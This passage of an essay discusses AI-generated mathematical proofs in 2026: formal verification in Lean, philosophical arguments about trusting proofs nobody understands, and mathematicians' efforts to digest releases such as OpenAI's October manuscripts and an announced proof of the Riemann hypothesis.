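The formal statement is a weaker point, because a kernel cannot check whether it means what people think it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of several famous problems. For any other result, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

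An automated prover can also leave out part of a theorem by mistake. One textbook problem asks for a proof that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. To weigh 5, for example, you put the 9 on one pan and the 3 and the 1 on the other with the object. Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, gave a valid proof that there is always a way but did not prove that there is only one.

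Buzzard describes a research example in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence told Buzzard that its system had formalized the whole paper in Lean. Buzzard and a colleague found that the code proved only that Erdős's conjecture is false if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. The list of axioms would not reveal this condition, because the unproved theorem was part of the statement, so a person had to read the statement to notice it.

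People have to do this reading for every result. A Google DeepMind text quoted in Zulip Chat Archive (2026) adds that many of the open problems given to AI systems are vaguely worded, so an expert still has to judge whether a formally verified proof answers the intended question. With verification, people therefore still need to understand the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. They can understand these without having a proof, as many do with the Riemann hypothesis.

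### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it. If you have good reasons to think your doctor's diagnosis is well founded, you have good reasons to believe it, even if you couldn't follow the evidence. Hardwig thought deferring to experts was often the most rational course, because someone who insisted on judging every question personally would hold many more badly founded beliefs.

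Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that reported an experiment on short-lived subatomic particles. No single author could have done all the work or justified every number in the paper. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such a case: either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or only the group knows. On both descriptions, if people should believe only what they can check for themselves, they would have to give up much of modern physics.

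Mathematicians also rely on one another's checking. Few number theorists have checked every theorem they cite, and no one person has checked the whole classification of finite simple groups. If they may rely on a colleague who has read a proof, it seems odd to forbid them to rely on a proof assistant's kernel that has checked every step.

But when a patient relies on a doctor, the doctor has the evidence, and the 99 physicists had it between them. In both cases, the people being trusted can answer questions about the reasons for the claim. Nobody can yet do this for the Riemann proof. The mathematicians who certified it know that a valid proof exists but not how it works.

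Hardwig later argued, in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), that relying on an expert means relying on that person's character: they must be honest, competent and careful, and must know the limits of their own competence. A kernel has no motive to be dishonest, and anyone can run it again. It can still be faulty, so it has to be tested, but tests of a program are easier to repeat than tests of a person's honesty. Hardwig's argument therefore supports relying on what one can't check personally, but it doesn't explain what makes a program worth relying on.

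### Computational reliabilism

Computer simulations can be opaque in the strong sense that Humphreys defined, meaning that no person could follow all of the relevant steps. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accepted this in "Grounds for Trust" (2018) but argued that people can still be justified in trusting the results.

They started from reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields true beliefs most of the time. You can trust your eyesight in good light without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek applied this to computing, so that someone may believe the result of a simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, even though nobody can survey its steps. They named four kinds of evidence for reliability:

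- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world;
- agreement between different models of the same thing;
- a history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgement of experts who build and use the programs.

Lean does well on all four. Con-leche's consistency proof is stronger than any ordinary test of a program. Several kernels agreed about the Riemann proof, and experts vetted its statement. Breitner says people have found very few serious bugs in the kernel over many years.

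The usual difficulty for reliabilism is deciding which process's reliability counts. An AI model, whose reliability is hard to estimate, produced the Riemann proof, and several kernels, whose reliability is well documented, then checked it. The kernels' reliability is what counts here, because they would have rejected a false proof from any source. Without a formal proof to check, people have to judge the AI model itself. Xena reports that three of OpenAI's papers have been retracted because of a sign error, all from the roughly 400 without Lean code. That is less than 1 per cent, but it counts only errors someone has found, and few people have read the papers closely. Most sciences have no equivalent of a kernel, so people working in them usually have to judge the model too.

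A good record can also go out of date. Lean earned its reputation mostly on proofs by people who wanted to get the mathematics right, and that record may not show how well its checkers withstand a skilled person trying to fool them. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in software, and Breitner describes a short spike of bugs found in Lean's checkers. This is a serious objection to relying on the record alone, and the developers' answer was to prove that the new kernels were consistent. Carneiro, who created lean4lean, had already found and fixed a bug while proving parts of that kernel correct. Durán and Formanek's argument is thus most convincing when people keep testing the method, especially after the kind of work it handles has changed.

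### Does an unintelligible proof do a proof's job?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a formal proof nobody understands doesn't do what mathematicians need a proof to do. They argue that proofs have justified mathematical beliefs because experts can grasp and share them. A proof gives its reader reasons that don't depend on anybody's testimony. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because several programs accepted a formal proof of it has no such reasons.

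The objection is right that something is missing. A mathematician who has worked through Euclid's proof can see why there are infinitely many primes. Running con-leche for three minutes gives no such understanding, and even someone who read all of the code might not learn why the hypothesis is true.

It is less clear that the justification lacks anything. De Toffoli and Duede themselves give the standard explanation of why informal proofs can establish their conclusions even though they often have gaps and small mistakes, which is that someone could in principle turn them into complete formal proofs. If an informal proof is convincing because a formal one could exist, an actual formal proof that several kernels have checked should be at least as convincing. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of statements,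 each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article that strictly follows this definition. The Riemann proof comes much closer to Hilbert's definition than a journal article does.

Formal proofs can also reduce reliance on testimony. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have not read Andrew Wiles's proof and rely on those who have. With a Lean proof, they can instead download a file and run a checker, if they have a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory. They still depend on the people who wrote the checker and vetted the statement, but not on an expert's opinion of the argument.

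De Toffoli and Duede could reply that "proof" should be reserved for arguments that people can understand. Mathematicians would then know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but would not yet have proved it. This usage is coherent, and it would remind people that work remains. But it gives nobody a reason to doubt the hypothesis. The objection is therefore about the Lean file's value to mathematicians, not whether its conclusion is correct.

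### Bessis on ideas that people can reuse

Bessis's objection is about value from the start, and he uses his own work as evidence. He counts a theorem about algebraic structures called Garside categories as his second-best result, although it was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was suspecting that such a theorem existed and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians adopted his concepts in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of the definitions to solve a well-known problem in his field. He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he solved the problem, although the solution did more for his reputation.

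If Bessis is right, a machine proof could settle a famous question but leave out the more valuable part, the concepts that people can use elsewhere. Bessis wrote this in April 2026, seven months before the Riemann proof, and so was not judging that proof. It may contain many good ideas, but no one can know until people have studied it. The first explanations and a much shorter version appeared within days.

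Buzzard distinguished value from correctness in his reaction to another Anthropic project. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean in late summer 2026. Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same. He compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool over it and wrote a blog post headlined "Anthropic has beaten me to it", but he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

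That judgement doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so the formalization confirmed something mathematicians already knew. Nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and for some purposes knowing the answer is enough. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, one need only try values up to 2(ln *n*)² to test a number *n*. For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 values. Alpöge's theorems include the generalization this test needs, so the guarantee no longer depends on an assumption. Computer scientists had already found another fast test that works without the assumption, but the example still shows that a theorem can be useful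 to people who don't know why it is true.

A theorem in Lean is also reusable in a narrow sense, since another Lean proof can cite it in a single line. AI systems can cite it this way immediately. That could widen the comprehension gap, because each new proof may depend on earlier ones that nobody has understood.

Mathematicians are starting to accept verification before explanation. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, notes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers on the equations of fluid flow now use Lean as a time-stamp, so they can claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way that others can follow. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because the Lean check had not finished. Checking a theorem in Lean first is a sensible precaution against errors, but it also lets people take credit for the theorem before they have explained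 it.

None of this answers Cohn's argument that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask. People posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 and had written it in Lean before Claude resolved it. If AI systems begin to choose their own questions and define their own concepts, the statements may become as hard to follow as the proofs. A kernel could still confirm that such a theorem was valid, but people would have to learn the new concepts to understand what the theorem meant.

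## The case that human understanding can catch up

Mathematicians have learned new concepts from almost unreadable work many times, so people who expect human understanding to catch up treat an AI proof that nobody understands as a first draft. They point out that people have usually simplified difficult proofs after discovering them, that AI systems can both find and explain results, and that many more people could work on understanding them.

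### From first draft to textbook

*The Future of Mathematics* (2026), by the logician Jeremy Avigad, gives an example of a difficult text that became clear. Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry appeared in print only in 1868, two years after his death, so readers could not ask him what he meant. The young Felix Klein found much of it "dark and difficult to understand". Klein later wrote that modern mathematicians, who had absorbed Riemann's ideas from the start, simply admired its clarity. This change took decades, and mathematicians had no fully rigorous treatment of the lecture's central concept, the manifold (a space that looks flat close up), until the twentieth century.

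People also shorten proofs, though a shorter proof may still explain little. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the number of configurations in the proof of the four-colour theorem from 1,834 to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them. Cases where understanding caught up are easier to remember than cases where it didn't. For example, fewer and fewer people understood the field of foliations, even though Thurston's theorems about them stayed in print.

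One advantage of a formal proof as a first draft is that someone who replaces a hundred pages of it with a new argument can rerun the proof checker to see whether the theorem still follows. Earlier mathematicians who simplified a long proof risked breaking it without noticing.

It is less clear how much AI systems can speed up the explaining. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* separates generating and verifying a proof from digesting it, a stage that Terence Tao calls "subjective and human-paced". Developers can train a model to find proofs by rewarding those that a kernel accepts, but they have to test whether an explanation works by trying it on people, which is much slower. AI systems may still become excellent at explaining, though each reader would have to do the work that Cohn describes.

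### Putting more people to work

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicts that all mathematicians will soon know what it feels like to be unable to keep up, but doesn't think they should give up. Sahai suggests that many research groups could each spend a term or a year on one extraordinary set of AI-produced ideas, with help from AI systems.

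To show why society should pay for this, Sahai imagines an AI system designing a fusion power plant that produces a terawatt, about a quarter of the world's electricity, using principles nobody had thought of. Before building it, people would need to know how to contain a failure and what happens to the stored energy during a shutdown. An AI system might prove that the plant is safe, but the proof would apply to a mathematical model of the plant. Someone would still have to judge how well the model matches reality. Sahai therefore wants a "deployable intellectual reserve", communities of mathematically trained people who can be called on to study important AI results.

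Sahai argues that a few people won't be enough, even if AI makes each person more effective, because deep understanding takes time and biology limits how much any one person can do. That is a good reason to want more people, but the number needed could grow very fast. If five people spent a year on each result in the earlier five-year example, the work would take 500 people in the first year and 8,000 in the fifth. If output kept doubling, it would take 256,000 in the tenth.

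Someone would also have to pay them. Hampshire, who is just starting out as a mathematician, objects in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026) that nobody will. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach and learn mathematics, but they expect theorems in return. The fusion plant is a good answer to this objection for results that governments or companies want to use, but a weaker one for most of pure mathematics.

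The mathematician Po-Shen Loh also expects a shortage of people, but for a different reason. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), Loh observes that no intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, and concludes that people need to keep leading every field. Loh argues that if an industry's first priority is to help humanity flourish, the advance of AI will create more necessary jobs than there are people to fill them, and the shortage will eventually force AI's advance to slow.

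If Loh is right, AI output can't outpace human capacity indefinitely, because it will have to wait for people. But the argument depends on companies adopting Loh's priority and sticking to it when they can't find enough staff. A company that expects its competitors to continue anyway has a strong reason not to wait.

### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks mathematicians would still have work to do if AI systems had already proved everything. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes his thought experiment about a library, generated by superintelligent AI systems, that holds every possible proof. Mathematicians could read any of the books but could never write a new proof. Litt thinks they "would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". He thinks his own job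 would not change, because it is already to try to understand things.

Mathematicians would have plenty to do. Most of the books would prove things nobody wants to know, such as 7,512 + 88 = 7,600. Every interesting theorem would have endless proofs, most of them full of pointless detours. Mathematicians would have to decide what to look up, find a proof that taught them something and work out how it fitted with what they already knew.

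In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) adds that a computer could already list theorems forever by applying the rules of deduction to the axioms, and that this can't be the goal of mathematics. A much better machine might choose interesting questions and write beautiful explanations, but it still wouldn't produce human understanding by itself.

Litt's library is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will leave mathematicians with nothing to do. But it holds infinitely many books, so its readers could never read them all. They could catch up only in the sense of understanding the results that matter to them.

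### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Even that would be impossible if people could never understand some important results. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues that there are no such results. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked why AI systems would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that a brain can run any program that a computer can, limited only by speed and memory, and that people can add to both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

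Deutsch argues that even if some concepts need a special piece of brain that people lack, an artificial device could replace it. The piece would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and the device could compute and send the same signals.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that people may be unable to grasp some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity* that if the obstacle is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

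The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. He thinks human minds are "cognitively closed" to the solutions of some philosophical problems, including how the brain produces consciousness, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can't lead us to understand them. It's hard to find evidence for this. Philosophers have failed to solve these problems for centuries, but mathematicians also failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Wiles did.

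A better objection to Deutsch is that running a program isn't the same as understanding what it does. One commenter on *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* imagines working out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write down. With endless paper and time, a person could follow the rules and still have no intuitive sense of the result. Another commenter accepts that someone whose brain was gradually enlarged might come to understand anything, but doubts that they could explain it to the person they used to be.

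One of Deutsch's own examples suggests that people might not catch up even if he is right and McGinn is wrong. Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but Deutsch expects that Hall never will because he won't want it enough to go through the process of learning. People could likewise be capable of understanding every AI result and still not understand most of them.

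AI models may already use concepts that people can't form. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish these from ideas that people probably wouldn't have had but can understand once stated. They point out that a model's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. That alone is not very worrying, because the same is true of most sets of whole numbers, and mathematicians manage well without them. As Pierucci and colleagues accept, only experiments can show whether trained models use any properties that people can't describe.

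Even if models do use such properties, none can appear in a Lean proof, because every definition in the proof is a finite string of symbols that a person can trace back to a few basic notions. People can therefore check any single step of a formal proof, however strange the thinking that produced it, though the proof may have too many steps for anyone to check them all.

### Short theorems with very long proofs

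As Yu and Jia noted, some theorems have only very long proofs. To see why, take a formal system that can express facts about whole numbers, proves nothing false about them and comes with a program for checking proofs. Suppose there were a function *f*, which a computer could calculate, such that every theorem *n* symbols long had a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. A computer could then find out whether any given statement is a theorem:

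1. Count the symbols in the statement to get *n*, and calculate *f*(*n*).
2. List every string of up to *f*(*n*) symbols. There are finitely many.
3. Check each string. If one of them is a proof of the statement, the statement is a theorem. If none is, it isn't a theorem, because a theorem would have a proof on the list.

This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always end with the right answer.

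Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every statement, whether the formal system can prove it. Such a procedure could also determine whether any given computer program will ever stop, by checking whether "this program stops" is a theorem. If the program stops, the system can prove that it does by writing out each step of the run. If the program runs for ever, the system has no proof that it stops, because it proves nothing false.

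But no program can answer that question correctly for every program. If one could, someone could use it to write another program that checks whether its own code will stop and then does the opposite. So the function *f* can't exist.

So for any computable limit on proof length based on a theorem's length, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds the limit. Joel Spencer called this a folk theorem from the 1930s in a 1983 note that *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov* reproduces. His example of such a limit is 10¹⁰⁰ × 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. For a ten-symbol theorem, that limit would be more than 10⁴⁰⁸ symbols, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

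*Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) explains that, for theorems of a given length, there is still a limit on how long the shortest proof can be. Only finitely many theorems have ten symbols, for example, so if we take the shortest proof of each, one of those proofs must be the longest. But no program can calculate this limit for every theorem length.

More hopefully, Kurt Gödel found that some statements with very long proofs in one formal system have much shorter proofs in a stronger one. The weaker system might be a theory of whole numbers, and the stronger one a theory that also covers sets of whole numbers. By his speed-up theorem, for any computable function *f*, some statement is provable in both systems, but its shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than *f*(*k*), where *k* is the length of its shortest proof in the stronger one. Gödel announced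 the theorem in 1936 without proving it, as Cavagnetto notes in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*. Buss gave the first publicly known proof in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994), measuring length by the number of steps.

One example is the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement shorter than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

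Suppose it did have such a short proof. The statement would then be false, and Peano arithmetic could show this by checking the short proof. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and disprove the statement, which is impossible if it is consistent. So the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it, but because the statement is true, any proof needs at least a googolplex symbols. If we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the short argument in this paragraph becomes a proof.

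A proof that looks hopelessly long may therefore have a short replacement that uses a new principle. This supports the idea of the first draft, if people have good reason to accept the principle.

Neither result shows that the theorems people care about have only very long proofs. Logicians constructed the googolplex statement to make a point. Harvey Friedman later found more natural examples, including a statement about trees (branching diagrams) whose shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least as long as a tower of 1,000 twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). But this statement has a short proof in a stronger system. Calude and Staiger also show in *Long and short proofs* that a theorem with only long proofs can be unimportant or even trivial.

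AI systems can't write a proof of 10⁴⁰⁸ symbols either. The worrying proofs are short enough for a machine to produce but too long for people to follow. Logic gives no estimate of how many important theorems have only proofs like that. Even the length of the Riemann proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof.

### What if the backlog keeps growing?

Even if Deutsch is right that every important theorem has a readable proof, people could still fall further behind, because being able to understand any one result doesn't mean being able to understand them all. Someone with a good library can read any book in it, but a lifetime is too short to read every one. This is the most serious objection to the idea that people can catch up, and better explanations and shorter proofs may not overcome it.

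Litt (2026) expects mathematicians to adapt, but *The End of Mathematics* describes how they might fail to. In its story, AI becomes much better than people at mathematics, yet progress stalls. Universities keep rewarding papers, so mathematicians ask AI systems to pick conjectures and settle them. They can produce several correct papers a day this way, and nobody reads most of them, sometimes not even the author. Colleagues stop discussing unfinished work because an AI system could complete it from a few hints. By 2029 AI systems are also building theories and posing conjectures, and it's unclear who is studying the results or training the next generation.

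Some of this has already started. Several colleagues have told Litt that they won't discuss work in progress. People are also posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians help one another, and since the start of 2025 this has probably been in large part because of AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan, who has used AI in a few papers, also fears that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them.

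The simplest reply is that people don't need to understand everything. Three groups proved Feige's 1/*e* conjecture almost simultaneously with very similar arguments, and Litt thinks such duplicates add almost nothing to mathematics, so counting papers overstates how much there is to learn. But someone has to decide which results deserve attention, and if people leave that to AI systems as well, they may never learn what they have missed.

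People can also learn many results at once by learning the idea behind them, as students of Riemann's geometry do. In the example where output doubles every year, people who can absorb 100 new ideas a year could keep up in the fifth year if each idea explained 16 results. By the tenth year, each idea would have to explain 512. That is possible in a field where one theory replaces hundreds of separate arguments, but some fields may not have such a theory.

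Litt's own answer is to change what universities reward. Litt argues that people can understand mathematics more deeply even as they become less necessary for producing it, and cares more about preserving learning seminars and students' conversations with professors than journals and peer review. Litt also warns against rewarding only the skills that AI systems still lack, because AI is improving much faster than universities can change. Changing these rewards is the most promising of the replies, since more people would want to explain results. If output kept doubling, the backlog would still grow, but people could keep up with the results they rely on or care about.

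Science may fill with claims nobody can audit, people may safely trust results they don't understand, or human understanding may catch up. Which of these happens depends on several factual questions. How quickly do people understand and shorten AI proofs, and is that speed increasing as fast as AI output? Does working with AI make people more capable, or do they lose the skills they need to judge its results? Do people still improve the best AI systems' work, or only slow it down? Can a weaker judge find a stronger system's errors when there is no formal proof to check? Can experiments and independent replication check results in other sciences the way a proof checker's kernel does in mathematics? And will universities, companies and governments pay people to explain results that already work?

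## How much of the AI mathematics of 2026 people have understood

The AI mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence so far of how quickly people can catch up, because experts cared about the problems and began reading the proofs as soon as they appeared. They could check some results almost at once, and they worked through one 199-page proof in less than two weeks. They have also learned much about the Riemann proof, but the published explanations still leave out its hardest step.

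### Results that people could check or simplify quickly

The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much the map stretches area near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it.

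*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts how Alpöge used Claude to find a map that has no inverse. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, with a highest degree of 7. To check it, you work out nine derivatives, combine them into the determinant and see that everything except a constant cancels. You then put two different points into the map and get the same answer for both, which shows that it has no inverse. A computer can do all this almost instantly. The example also disproves the Jacobian conjecture for any larger number of variables, since you can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

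In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, published in July, Terence Tao called the example extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. So the polynomials probably have some structure that makes them work, but calculating the determinant doesn't reveal it.

Hadamard matrices are another case where checking is easy. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Alpöge and colleagues, again with Claude's help, found one for each of the twelve sizes below 2,000 that were still unsolved. To check the smallest, which is 668 by 668, a program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. But someone who looks at all 446,224 entries may learn nothing about why such a grid exists.

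The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was an argument and not just an example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Most computer scientists believed any method would need exponential time, but OpenAI's AI found one whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A person who simplifies a proof usually has to know what the original does, so the simpler proofs are better evidence of understanding than a Lean check, though they are weaker evidence if an AI model did the simplifying.

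People have had less to work with on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that this can happen without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The two had not yet released the numerical part when *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared, so other people couldn't study it. Part of the delay comes from these researchers' habit of claiming a theorem in Lean before they write it up. Even after its release, the numerical part may explain as little as Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases did, because it is a long calculation with particular numbers.

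### OpenAI's October release

The biggest test of people's capacity to absorb results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems at once, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three the next day, leaving the 719 that Huiberts counted. Other published counts of the same release differ. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of 372 papers, while the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, writes of over 700.

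The same distinction, between problems and papers, probably explains the conflicting figures for Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 156. OpenAI's figure of 162 is close to this, so it is probably also a count of problems, whereas the Xena post's 325 is a count of papers. If so, DeMillo and Lipton's figure of 560 manuscripts without a Lean check is too high.

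Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The rest are general proofs, so most are probably harder to check than the Jacobian example.

The sign error behind the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. But when papers depend on each other, an error in one can affect the others, and reading takes longer. For example, OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper is 62 pages long but relies on two other new papers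 in the release, so readers have to understand those too to follow the whole argument.

Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in papers that were "atrociously written" and failed to credit earlier work properly. The most detailed complaint came from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's release included a proof of the conjecture, with Lean code. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first impressions. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and said it cited irrelevant work and relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied.

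Moshkovitz wanted two facts about a test at the centre of the proof. Completeness means that a correctly encoded message usually passes the test, and soundness means that anything that often passes must resemble a correct encoding. A well-written paper would state both together, but she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra, which assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. She also found the encoding itself bizarre, which better writing would not have fixed. It was a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists normally use, and she suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

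The amount of reading was another obstacle. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton listed three solved problems he cared about and said there were at least ten more. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take him months. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so 13 such results would take about as much as 39 hours of thinking.

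Readers also had little information about how the model found its proofs, since OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition, and funding for workshops on understanding major AI results. If it keeps these promises, the next release should be easier to read, but people will still need time to read it.

### How mathematicians reacted

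Some mathematicians recognised their own ideas in the release. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with a more flexible object from another field, appeared in the solutions of two very different problems. He was stunned by how creatively the model had used it. A reader who already knows the main trick can understand a proof much faster, so AI results that apply known ideas to new problems should be among the easier ones to understand.

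Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, but he expected a race to understand them. He thinks AI companies are as entitled as anyone to try to solve open problems, even if mathematicians would have enjoyed solving them. But he also thinks human understanding should stay at the centre of mathematics. One reason he gives is that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

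One result answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most researchers expected. An unexpected result leaves more to explain than one that experts had long believed. Moshkovitz never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, so its proof confirmed her understanding of the subject. Researchers who expected the opposite answer about quantum computers have to work out where their understanding was wrong, which a Lean check of the proof can't show.

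Calegari compares the OpenAI release with the classification of finite simple groups. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to complete the classification, and in 1983 he declared it finished, although others needed about two more decades to settle one case. Calegari calls the classification a huge success but also a failure, because interest in the field cooled once its famous problem was solved, even though rich questions remained. He suggests that for some fields the release may feel as if someone had dropped the whole classification on a group theorist's floor in 1970, smudged and with the pages out of order.

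Understanding the classification took organised work even after the proof was finished. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a revised version of it, and Calegari thinks other fields now need similar efforts. He wants universities to reward this work in hiring and mathematicians to treat solved problems as starting points for new investigations. If they instead treat a field as finished, they could lose their understanding of it even though every theorem is correct, as happened with foliations.

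### The proof that experts unpacked in two weeks

The most celebrated result in the release shows that people can sometimes catch up quickly. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis: the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. The new result means that the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 10⁸.

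Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by 19 October, 13 days after its release, and contrasts it with other recent AI proofs. Tim Santens, writing for Proofs and Prompts, had thought of the hypothesis as complete science fiction. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University saying that one of the October proofs would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal".

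The proof was probably easier to understand because it used familiar ideas. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for estimating how many numbers have a given property) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Experts who knew both methods could focus on how the paper combined them. The proof was also famous, which attracted highly skilled readers. Most of the other 371 results will not get that much attention, so 13 days is probably an optimistic estimate for them.

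### Inside the Riemann proof

Nobody is likely to learn the Riemann proof from its first informal text. If that text runs to 60,000 pages, as Landymore reports, it would take 12 years to read at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than 50 years at the same rate, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The two figures may describe different drafts.

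The outline is much shorter. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components and finds one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps:

1. **Bound a sum over the primes.** Subtract the expected value from a sum over the primes up to *x*. Combine several such sums and show that the result stays below about *x*^(1/2) throughout a long range of values of *x*. The bound's exponent can be as close to 1/2 as one likes, and there are suitable ranges as far out as one likes.
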